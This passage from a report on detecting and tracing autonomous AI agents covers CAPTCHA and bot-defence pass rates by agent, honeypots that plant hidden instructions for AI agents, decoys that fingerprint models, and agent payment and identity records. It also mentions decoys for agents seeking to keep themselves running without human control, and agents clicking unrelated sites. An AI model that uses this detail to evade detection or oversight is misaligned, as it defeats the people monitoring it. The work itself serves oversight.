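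| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 (scoring) | Prosopo (puzzle) | Anubis (proof-of-work) | Turnstile (mainly scoring) | Cloudflare's free bot controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| OpenClaw, both models | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
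| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Browser Use, local and cloud | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, stealth | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Skyvern | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, ordinary mode | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI, two stealth modes | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | One of two passed | Passed |
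| Scripted browsers | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Simple download tools | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |

The Prosopo puzzle stopped most of the agents, while Anubis stopped only the download tools. Turnstile never formally refused ChatGPT Agent but left it waiting indefinitely.

The researchers also tested two combinations of defences. The first used robots.txt, the user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis, and admitted exactly the agents that had passed Prosopo alone. The second used robots.txt, the user-agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free controls. It stopped only one agent setup that had passed each of its parts separately. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 passed both combinations.

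The table records whether a tool got through, not how often. If a tool failed with the normal prompt, the researchers tried one that gave it more freedom, but this did not improve the overall success rate. The local tools connected from a university network, and the researchers think its good reputation explains why Cloudflare's free controls admitted even the download tools. Local agents on less trusted networks might do worse.

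Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo puzzle in 20 attempts, citing safety guidelines, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks. A failed puzzle may therefore reflect the model developer's policy rather than the model's ability, and an operator could choose a model that refuses less often.

Failed attempts can also leave evidence. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the puzzle page repeatedly, and ChatGPT Agent, when stuck at Turnstile, sometimes went to the researchers' other test sites and clicked buttons there. An inspector could look for these patterns in an ordinary server log.

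### Agents that sites can recognise but do not block

The researchers' classifier could identify every tool in the study from its technical traces, yet several tools got past all the defences. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained on labelled visits by each tool, while the defences had to work without such examples. Commercial defences also have to avoid turning away customers, so they may let doubtful visitors through.

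If the inspector asks a website only for the visits it blocked, she will miss agents that it recognised and admitted. The telecom carrier described earlier, for example, scored a stream of visits as automated and let it continue. She should also ask for the scores and the results of any challenges, but not treat a passed challenge as proof that the visitor is human.

### How newer models do on CAPTCHAs

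In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark with 20 types of CAPTCHA, and every agent did far worse. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types, and the best model solved 90% of the puzzles on clean pages. The two benchmarks use different puzzles, so the difference between their results is only a rough indication of progress.

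The table shows the three models that did best on clean pages.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page, ten types | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page, ten types | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions, five types | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Solving process also checked, eight types | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

In the last test, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fit a valid way of solving the puzzle. Without this check, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 88.0% of the same eight puzzle types. A site may therefore learn more from how a visitor solves a puzzle than from the answer. But the main results include no human participants, so they do not show how many people the check would reject.

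An agent with a low pass rate may still get through by retrying. If each attempt succeeds 23.8% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.762⁵, or about 74%. The models in the test also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

### What challenges cost people

People fail CAPTCHA puzzles too. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), they passed 78% of the puzzles that involved judging brightness. They read distorted words correctly 84% of the time, while a small model trained on the benchmark's puzzles scored 98.5%. A site that used the distorted-word puzzle could therefore turn away a larger share of people than of agents.

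When agents are rare, a failed puzzle is especially weak evidence that a visitor is an agent. Suppose a site challenges 1,000 people and four agents, roughly the ratio in Packer's count. If people pass 93.3% of the time, 67 of them fail. Even if all four agents fail, 94% of the visitors who fail are people.

Sites that challenge only suspicious visitors spare most customers but burden people with unusual browsers or networks, who may also wait longer. The researchers suspect that unusual headers kept ChatGPT Agent waiting at Turnstile, and a person whose browser sent similar headers might get stuck too. Proof-of-work takes longest on slow devices. An old phone that makes 50,000 tries a second would need about 1.3 seconds for the example above.

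Challenges can shut out some disabled people. A blind person cannot solve a picture puzzle, and an audio version does not help someone who is also deaf. Dragging a piece into place is difficult with a hand tremor. A system that checks how visitors solve the puzzle could also reject people who use a keyboard or assistive software, even if their answer is right. Invisible scoring avoids the puzzle, but Fayolle and colleagues cite research raising accessibility and privacy concerns about newer CAPTCHAs too.

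Some disabled people may use an agent because they find a website hard to use, and a challenge that blocks the agent would also exclude them. Personhood credentials could let some people skip the challenge.

### Decoy links and generated mazes

A simple trap is a link hidden on the screen but present in the page's code. Most people will never click it, but software that reads the code may follow it. Screen readers also work from the code, so a badly built trap can catch a blind person. An agent that works from screenshots would probably miss the link, so a visitor that doesn't click it may still be an agent.

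Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads bots through pages generated by AI. Lee and Elmore announced three options for site owners, due towards the end of 2026: an endless maze of linked pages, a summary that is useless for training AI, or false content such as made-up prices. Fayolle and colleagues left AI Labyrinth out of their tests because it handles visitors that Cloudflare has already identified as bots. It therefore mainly wastes a bot's time, though a visitor who keeps following links through such a maze is unlikely to be a person.

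The false prices could do harm if Cloudflare mistook a person for a bot. They could also mislead a customer whose agent was comparing prices for her.

Lee and Elmore also plan to let sites randomly block, challenge or admit suspected bots. They argue that a consistent response helps bot developers work out how the defence operates. Random responses would also make the records harder to interpret, because an inspector could not infer that Cloudflare had considered an admitted visit harmless.

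### Hidden text on decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract attackers. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) built one to find AI agents among the many programs that constantly try to break into servers. They placed decoy servers at ten network addresses in various countries and hid instructions for language models in the servers' login messages, command outputs and files.

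The project used two tests. A visitor that followed a hidden instruction was probably not an ordinary bot, because such bots don't understand text. If it also replied within about 1.7 seconds, it was probably not a person, who would need more time to read and type. Speed alone could not distinguish agents, since most ordinary bots were just as fast. The project calls a visitor that passes the first test a "potential" agent and one that passes both "confirmed".

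| Date of count | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, after about three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | not reported |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The December figures come from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, and the latest figures come from a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) on detecting AI-run cyberattacks.

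Reworr and Volkov describe two sessions that show why both tests matter. In one, the visitor followed the hidden instruction and had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. In the other, the visitor also followed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and was probably a person.

The 14 potential agents may not be 14 separate agents. According to the dashboard, they were 14 attempts from seven network addresses, and six of the attempts came from two nearly identical addresses. The three confirmed agents each came from a different address.

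AI agents may attack more often than these low counts imply, because the decoys mostly attract opportunistic scans, and an agent sent against a chosen company would have no reason to visit them. Agents have also become better at ignoring hidden instructions. The speed threshold for telling agents from people came from tests with GPT-4o, so an agent that reasons for longer before each command could be mistaken for a person.

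According to a summary on daily.dev, a decoy website with hidden text recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from a suspected agent. The visitor switched between tools, picked fake passwords out of the page's code and changed its strategy partway through. A skilled person with scripts could do the same. The requests came through an exit point of the anonymity network Tor that many people share, so they may have come from more than one source.

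Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that honeypots produce almost no false alarms because they have no legitimate users. This is true for detecting intruders, but identifying an intruder as an AI agent takes further evidence. A honeypot also won't detect a barred agent that only shops or sends email.

The report suggests two uses, both still speculative, that are closer to the inspector's problem. Decoys placed near computing capacity, cloud passwords or cryptocurrency wallets might attract an agent that is trying to keep itself running without human control. Pauses at decision points might indicate that a person is reviewing the agent's work.

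*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) demonstrates decoy credentials, loops that hold an agent, and ways to make an agent run code that could give the defender access to the attacker's systems. An inspector would need clear legal authority before using that access.

### Decoys that make an agent write

A decoy yields more evidence the longer an agent interacts with it. *Honeyval* (2026) compared decoys that follow fixed rules with decoys in which a language model writes the replies. Most hacking agents interacted longer with the language-model decoys and largely failed to recognise them as decoys.

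*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that don't depend on an agent obeying hidden text. To get what looks like a valuable password, the agent has to state which model it runs on and write a short text, such as a record of a software change. Models differ in the wording and details of these texts.

The researchers measure how well a question separates two models by the total variation distance between their answers:

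Distance = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of the difference between the two models' probabilities of giving that answer

Suppose a form asks for a username. One model enters "admin" 70% of the time and "test" 30%, while another enters "admin" 20% of the time and "test" 80%. The total variation distance between the models' answers is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. If both models are equally likely to visit, the best guess from one answer is right 75% of the time. That accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance, at a distance of 0 and 100% at a distance of 1.

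On two decoys, the writing classifier identified the right model among 15 in 90% to 92% of cases when tested on harnesses or types of task missing from its training data. This is much better than Lugoloobi and colleagues' results from clicks and timing, which fell to about chance when the harness changed. But part of the advantage comes from agents that state their model. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, although the writing still helped to identify the models.

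The decoys can also reveal the harness. One delays its response and records how long the harness waits before timing out. Using several such tests, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was running in 92% of runs.

All these results come from experiments with the researchers' own agents. Real attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its operator had prepared it for them, and 19% otherwise.

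## Payments made by agents

An agent that gets past a website's defences may still have to pay for something. Payments are useful to the inspector because they usually involve a company that knows who its customer is. However, card companies designed their checks to confirm that the cardholder approved a purchase, and had little reason to check whether a person or a program placed the order.

### How an online card payment works

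When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the details to its processor, a company such as Stripe or Adyen that handles card payments for shops. The processor passes them to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, usually through the shop's bank, and the network passes them to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer then approves or declines the payment. The shop knows what is in the basket and how the visitor behaved on its pages. The processor sees the amount, the card and often some details of the device, across many shops. The network sees the card's payments at every shop, but usually not what the customer bought. The issuer sees little of the visit, but knows the customer's name and past spending.

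Many shops store a customer's card so the customer can reuse it without retyping the number. They often store a token, a substitute number that works only under certain conditions, such as at one shop.

### One $80 purchase made three ways

Suppose a woman buys headphones for $80. In the first case, she logs in to the shop herself and pays with her saved card.

In the second case, she uses a declared agent with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the steps.

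1. She adds her card to the wallet once.
2. The agent finds the headphones, and she reviews the item, the total and the selected card.
3. She approves the payment with a security check, such as Face ID. This creates a record of what she authorised.
4. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The shop takes payment with the token, and the issuer charges $80 to her card. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number.

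In the third case, she tells an undeclared local agent in her own browser to buy the headphones. The agent uses her logged-in session and pays with the stored card.

| Record | She buys them herself | Declared agent | Undeclared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's web log | Ordinary browser | Signed requests, if the agent signs and the shop keeps the headers | Ordinary browser |
| Behaviour on the page, if the shop collects it | Human typing and pointer movement | Automated | Automated |
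| Card details at the shop | Stored card | New token from the card network | Stored card |
| Issuer's record | $80, shop, time, card | The same, plus a token that the network can link to the wallet | $80, shop, time, card |
| Evidence of approval | Her login, perhaps a check by her bank | Record of the item, total and card she approved | Her login, perhaps a check by her bank |
| Agent provider's record | None | Her account and the approval | Perhaps a task log, but nothing in the payment points to it |

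The first and third cases produce the same payment records. Only the shop has evidence that a program placed the third order, and only if it collected behavioural data during the visit.

A shop that ignores signatures may also overlook the declared agent, because the wallet's tokens work in existing checkouts and the purchase can look like an ordinary card payment. The inspector would do better to ask the card network or OpenAI about these purchases.

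### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. *Securing agentic commerce*, an October 2025 Cloudflare post by Lohe and Allen, explains that an agent's developer registers with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests to shops. Each signature includes a tag that shows whether the agent is there to browse or pay.

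Signatures under these schemes must also include a nonce. Cloudflare rejects any nonce it has recently seen, which its ordinary Web Bot Auth check does not do. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for an hour and covers the site and page but not the price.

Visa says its scheme lets an agent send payment data and indicate whether the customer already has an account with the shop, as well as identify itself. The shop or its network firm checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, VentureBeat reports. An inspector could therefore find the signed requests in their logs and ask Visa who registered the key.

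Mastercard also gives the agent a token for the card, with controls on individual transactions. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that under Agent Pay both the shop and the issuer know that an agent is involved. An issuer could then list a customer's agent purchases, which it cannot do for an undeclared agent. Mastercard opposes one-time virtual card numbers as an alternative. Such a number can limit what an agent spends, but the shop probably can't distinguish it from any other card number.

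Another Mastercard specification, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes it as a signed chain from the issuer to the user to the agent. The chain proves that the cardholder authorised the agent but, as Pico points out, not that the agent is trustworthy. If the buyer is present, Verifiable Intent confirms that she approved the basket. According to The Paypers, if the agent is acting alone, the record helps the shop decide whether to ask her for confirmation.

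Both schemes are in use, but on a small scale. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive called the business "very small". In November, Visa (2026) announced that more than 175 issuers in 45 markets had joined its programme for testing agent payments, along with over 140 shops, processors and other firms that accept cards. Mastercard has a large deployment in Shopify's Shop Pay, but its chief executive said the numbers were not yet significant. These admissions are credible because both companies would benefit from reporting high figures.

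The only estimate for the whole market is second-hand. Hobart-Williams reports that in July Mastercard cited research putting agents' share of online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. If these figures are right, the average agent purchase is worth about half the overall average. It isn't clear whether the figures include purchases where an agent chose the product and a person paid.

### Google's signed mandates

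Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces evidence of what the user allowed and what the agent bought. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of permission. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. (The first version had three, for intent, cart and payment, so *Agents of Commerce* and other older descriptions no longer match it.)

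If the user is present, she sees the finished order and approves it. If she wants the agent to buy the headphones on its own, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. She approves limits, such as one pair of headphones for up to $100 by Friday. She does this on a screen that ordinary code controls, because a language model might misrepresent what she is signing. The resulting "open" mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
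2. The shop signs a description of the order, with the headphones and the $80 price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, which ties them to this order.
4. The shop checks the purchase mandate against her limits. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate, and the card network may do so too.
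5. The shop and its processor return receipts that refer to the mandates.

In a dispute, the agent or the shop can produce the purchase mandate. The payment mandate can come from the agent, the company holding the card details, the network or the processor. An inspector needs both mandates to connect the payment to the headphones. The specification leaves retention periods for others to set, so the mandates might no longer exist if an inspector requests them months later.

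The signature on an AP2 mandate may not be the user's. The protocol lets the company checking a mandate rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's credential. The mandate is then only as reliable as the provider's record of the user's approval.

Eco, a stablecoin payments company, reports that sixty organisations endorsed AP2 at its launch and that version 0.2 came out in April 2026. Endorsements are poor evidence of use, since an organisation can endorse a protocol without processing a payment with it.

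### The protocol from OpenAI and Stripe

The Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a restricted token instead of AP2's mandate. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request based on what the user chose in ChatGPT, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The shop's processor receives the request and returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop. If OpenAI set the maximum at $80, the shop could not use the token to charge $100.

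The shop remains the seller and, according to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, handles the payment like any other order. The evidence is therefore split between OpenAI, which has the user's selection and the limits it set, and the shop and its processor, which have the order and the charge. Shops can accept or decline purchases from particular agents, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's website, so they must have some way to tell agents apart.

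The protocol's first major use was Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in autumn 2025 but soon changed its approach, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Eco reports that OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, although work on the protocol continued.

ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's newer attempt, is open only to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. For now, each purchase is therefore evidence that someone with access to the user's device approved something on that date.

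### What fraud scoring can notice

Processors, networks and issuers score payments for fraud before approving them. They typically consider the amount, the shop, the device, the delivery address and how often someone has used the card in the past hour. A stolen card often produces an odd combination, such as a new device, a new address and several expensive orders in a row.

Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns that agent purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has asked several fraud-prevention companies to help their systems recognise purchases from its wallet. A cloud agent that enters card details from a data centre at an unfamiliar shop could well raise the purchase's fraud score.

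The system has much less to detect when the undeclared agent in the example makes a purchase. The device, delivery address, shop and card are all familiar, and $80 is an ordinary amount. Developers often train fraud models on chargebacks, which are payments that banks reversed after a cardholder disputed them. The cardholder in the example wanted the headphones and has no reason to dispute the payment, so it would enter the training data as a legitimate purchase. A model that gets better at finding unwanted payments should therefore approve hers more readily.

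Even when a fraud score flags a payment made by an agent, the payment is recorded as suspected fraud. The bank may ask the cardholder whether she recognises the payment, and if she does, it will probably close the alert without noting that an agent was involved.

Fraud alerts, like failed CAPTCHAs, are a poor way to identify agents because agents are rare. If a system flagged half of agent purchases and 1% of all others, then at Mastercard's figure of 0.4%, five out of six alerts would be for purchases not made by agents.

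Mastercard recently launched Agentic Trust Intelligence, a tool for assessing purchases made by any AI agent. Before relying on such a tool, the inspector should ask what share of undeclared agents it found in testing, and how the testers knew which purchases those agents had made.

### Stablecoin payments and x402

Agents can also pay without a card by using stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The owner holds them in a wallet, which has a public address and a private key that authorises transfers. Software can create a wallet instantly, without involving a bank or giving a name. A public ledger called a blockchain records the time, amount and both addresses of every transfer.

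x402 is a protocol for paying this way within a web request. A program asks for something, such as a page of market data, and the server replies with a price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and covers the fee.

Anyone can look up an x402 payment on the ledger, but the record doesn't show whether an AI agent or a scheduled script made it. The ledger doesn't even label the payment as x402, because the web exchange takes place elsewhere. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the payment looks the same as any other authorised transfer of its type in USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin.

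Researchers identify x402 payments indirectly. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted authorised USDC transfers through 30 known facilitators on Base, a blockchain developed by the exchange Coinbase. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over the 280 days to June 2026, an average of about 32 cents each.

### How much of this activity is genuine

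Most of these payments were not independent purchases. Ling and colleagues found that only 15% reached a party outside any group of linked wallets they could identify. Another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked wallets that were not fully closed. The researchers classed the remaining 21.2% as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group.

In one group, a funder spread $10,000 over 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. The address received about $416,000 in total because the same money circulated many times. About 98% of that total went back to the funder.

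Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees, roughly a quarter of a cent each. The facilitators paid these fees, so a company that wants to appear popular can make millions of payments at almost no cost to itself.

Some of the linked payments may still reflect real demand. A company that hosts wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, which produces the same pattern as faked activity. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for the genuine, independent payments. The lower bound is $187,861, the amount that reached services listed in a public catalogue of x402 sellers, and the upper bound is $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably fictitious.

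*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) estimates how much money agents paid. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million.

- The permissive test counted wallets whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount.
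- The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller.

The tests put agents' share at 7.5% and 0.6% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million and $150,000.

| Estimate | Coverage | All payments | After removing suspect payments | By agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million | no estimate |
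| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

A third analysis, by Visa and the data firm Artemis, put adjusted x402 volume at $19 million and attributed about 90% of it to about 4,000 wallets, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. Artemis had earlier classed an average of 64% of daily payments as gamed over the three months to February 2026, Four Pillars reports, but Artemis keeps its full method secret so that nobody can design activity to avoid detection.

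The analyses agree fairly well that at least half the value is suspect. The estimate for agents is much weaker, because Hodge did not check his tests against wallets known to belong to agents. He acknowledges that an agent that repeatedly buys from one service at a fixed price would count as a script. A script that buys at varying prices could also count as an agent, so an inspector cannot conclude that a wallet belongs to an agent just because it passes either test.

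### From a wallet to a person

The ledger can still lead to a person if the money passed through a company that knows who its customers are, most commonly an exchange, where people trade ordinary money for digital tokens.

Ling and colleagues found three wallets that made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds, which suggests that one party controlled them. Their first funds came from wallets belonging to the exchanges Binance and Gate. An inspector with the legal power to do so could give these exchanges the transfer details and ask which customers had withdrawn the money. The exchanges could name the account holders, but the inspector would still have to establish who ran the software. In other cases, the money might come from an exchange that does not verify its customers' identities.

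A hosting service that owns a wallet should know which customer uses it. The seller's web server received the request that came with the payment, so its log may contain a network address and a user-agent string. Matching the log to the ledger by time and amount would link the wallet to the technical traces described earlier.

Companies at some of these points can also freeze funds. An exchange can lock a customer's account, and Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC, wherever its owner lives. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value was in USDC, so Circle could stop almost any wallet that now pays through x402, though it would probably want a legal order first. A facilitator can refuse to submit a wallet's payments, but the payer could switch to another. None of these measures identifies the operator, who may have other wallets.

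Small, frequent payments make it harder to notice that there is anything to freeze. Banks and exchanges often look for large transfers, but Hodge notes that agent payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and exceed nearly every threshold for the number of payments. A monitoring system designed for people could miss a wallet that makes thousands of one-cent payments, or raise so many alerts that nobody reads them.

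### Using payment records to enforce a rule

The most useful payment record for a rule against agents that run for days without approval is one that shows when a person last approved something. AP2 distinguishes between orders that the user approved herself and orders that the agent approved within her limits. It allows only one completed order under each open mandate, which records those limits. If she signed the mandate a week before the agent placed the order, she may have left the agent to work alone for that week, but the mandate would not show that it ran the whole time. A fresh approval every few hours would suggest that she was around, but it would cover only the purchases, not the agent's other activity.

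The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. An inspector could then see how much freedom the user gave the agent, but would no longer have a dated approval for each purchase.

A spending limit restricts the damage an agent can do, and it works best if someone other than the agent enforces it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents wallets and had sellers ask them to pay again for data they had already bought. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Correcting an agent's answer does not reverse a settled x402 payment, so the limit has to apply before the agent pays. Even with a spending limit, an agent could run for a long time, since $100 would last more than a year at a cent an hour.

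Payments also offer a way to stop an agent without access to the computer it runs on. An issuer or network can cancel an agent's token and leave the customer's card working. A card network can remove the agent's key from its directory, and shops that require a valid signature would then reject the agent. For an undeclared agent with a stored card, the issuer would have to block the card itself, which would also stop its owner from using it.

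An agent that only reads or sends messages may never make a payment of its own, so none of these measures would affect it. But running a model for days costs money, and an operator without its own hardware probably pays a model provider or cloud company. That company's billing records could identify the operator, and closing the account could stop the agent.

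## Identity checks when an account is opened

A cloud company's billing records lead an inspector to an agent's operator only if the company knows who its customer is. The law requires banks to find this out through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. An agent that works for days at a time may need several accounts, such as those for email, phone service, payments and a rented server. The companies that provide these accounts vary widely in how thoroughly they check their customers' identities.

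### The steps of a full check

US banking rules show what a full check involves.

1. Collecting details. The bank asks for a name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Considers Requiring Banks To Collect Citizenship Information From Their Customers*. A rule from 2003 requires it to do this before it opens the account, as Goodwin's *Agencies Permit Banks And Credit Unions To Obtain Customer TINs* (2025) explains.
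2. Checking documents. The bank usually examines a passport or driving licence. It may also compare the customer's details with public databases or a credit agency's records.
3. Matching a live face. If the customer applies online, software typically compares a selfie with the photo on the document and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) treats these as two separate tests, both of which the customer must pass.
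4. Screening. The bank looks for the customer's name on lists of sanctioned people and suspected terrorists.
5. Finding the owners. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it, plus one person who controls it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). If five partners own 20% each, the bank has to name only the person in control.
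6. Monitoring. The bank watches the account for suspicious transactions and updates its records when the risk calls for it.

A bank is less certain of who owns a company than of who an individual customer is. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that the bank must verify the identity of each named owner, but may take the company's word that this person is the owner unless it has reason to doubt this.

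### What other companies ask for

The table gives typical practice, which varies by country and company.

| Account | Identity check at opening | What an inspector could hope to find |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Full check, required by law | Verified name and address; a company's owners |
| Crypto exchange | Required in the US, the EU and many other places; some exchanges elsewhere skip it | Verified name, wallet addresses |
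| Cloud provider | Usually an email address, a phone number and a payment card | Contact details, card, usage logs |
| Phone company | An identity document in many countries; elsewhere, prepaid numbers need none | Verified name in some countries |
| Email service | Usually none, though some ask for a phone number | Login times, network addresses, recovery contact |

Companies with weak identity checks often rely on a stronger check done by another company. A cloud provider that accepts a payment card, for example, relies on the card issuer to have verified the cardholder's identity. The inspector should therefore start with the agent's account that had the strictest check and look for links to its other accounts, such as a card that pays for the server or a phone number that secures the email account.

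In June 2026, US regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers collect the same kinds of customer details as banks and screen customers against terrorist lists, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoin issuers* (2026). Biometric Update's *US stablecoin rules could accelerate adoption of digital identity credentials* reports that the rule would cover customers who open accounts directly with an issuer. But an agent can receive stablecoins from someone else into a wallet that its own software created, so the rule would presumably not identify the owners of many of the wallets that pay through x402.

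### An agent that uses its owner's account

A passed check is good evidence that a real person or firm opened the account, but it does not show who uses the account afterwards or whether that user is a person.

The most common example is probably an agent that uses its owner's password. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, such an agent has the same permissions as the customer, and the bank's systems cannot tell the two apart and keep no separate record of the agent's actions.

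In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they do not allow outside AI agents to log in as customers or move customers' money. Wells Fargo did not block agents, but within the same week it rewrote its terms so that customers use them at their own risk. The firms' reasons included security and the possibility that agents would move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest, which would cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate.

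Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks an agent that is trying to move client money. Schwab can therefore recognise at least some agents, despite the claim that they are indistinguishable. Nobody outside Schwab knows how many it misses, and the count may leave out agents that only read balances.

The new terms make customers responsible to the bank for what their agents do. From January 2027, JPMorgan will treat anything an agent does with a customer's access as authorised by the customer. Wells Fargo's terms also disclaim any duty to monitor agents. The inspector then has a verified name and a person who has accepted responsibility, but the bank has less reason to record which actions were the agent's. To show that an agent was at work, she would need the behavioural evidence described earlier or a declaration from the agent. Meta is developing a protocol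 called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer, but customers have a reason not to use Poppy if their bank blocks agents.

### An account in someone else's name

An operator who does not want to be found can use an account in someone else's name, so the company has the wrong person on record. That person may have opened the account honestly and then rented it out, or may not know it exists.

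Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long an AI agent can keep such an account. The closest evidence comes from North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at US companies under borrowed or stolen identities. They were human and mostly had to pass employers' checks rather than banks', but they also had to stay unnoticed under another name.

Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) covers the prosecution of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who helped place workers at American firms. The Hacker News' *Ukrainian National Sentenced to 5 Years in North Korea IT Worker Fraud* (2026) covers the prosecution of Oleksandr Didenko, who sold and rented out identities. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* covers the prosecutions of Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot, who each kept company laptops for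 workers overseas.

| Defendant | Period | Approximate length | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | About 2021 to October 2024 | 3 to 4 years | At least 80 stolen identities, over 100 companies |
| Didenko | Start of 2021 to May 2024 | 3 years 4 months | Up to 871 identities, 40 companies |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | 4 years 2 months | At least three workers |
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | 1 year 1 month | At least four companies |

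These periods describe whole schemes, and a single identity may have lasted for much less time. The table also leaves out undiscovered schemes and attempts that failed in the first week. It shows that borrowed identities can support an operation for years, but not how long a typical one lasts. Prosecutions have not ended the practice. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

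The Wangs' case also shows the limits of checking a company's owners. They set up shell companies with no staff or business, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars from employers. A bank that asked who owned these companies could have received a true answer, because the Wangs were real people living in New Jersey. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes a security researcher who says that a US person, a US address and a front company together kept suspicion down when the workers were hired and afterwards.

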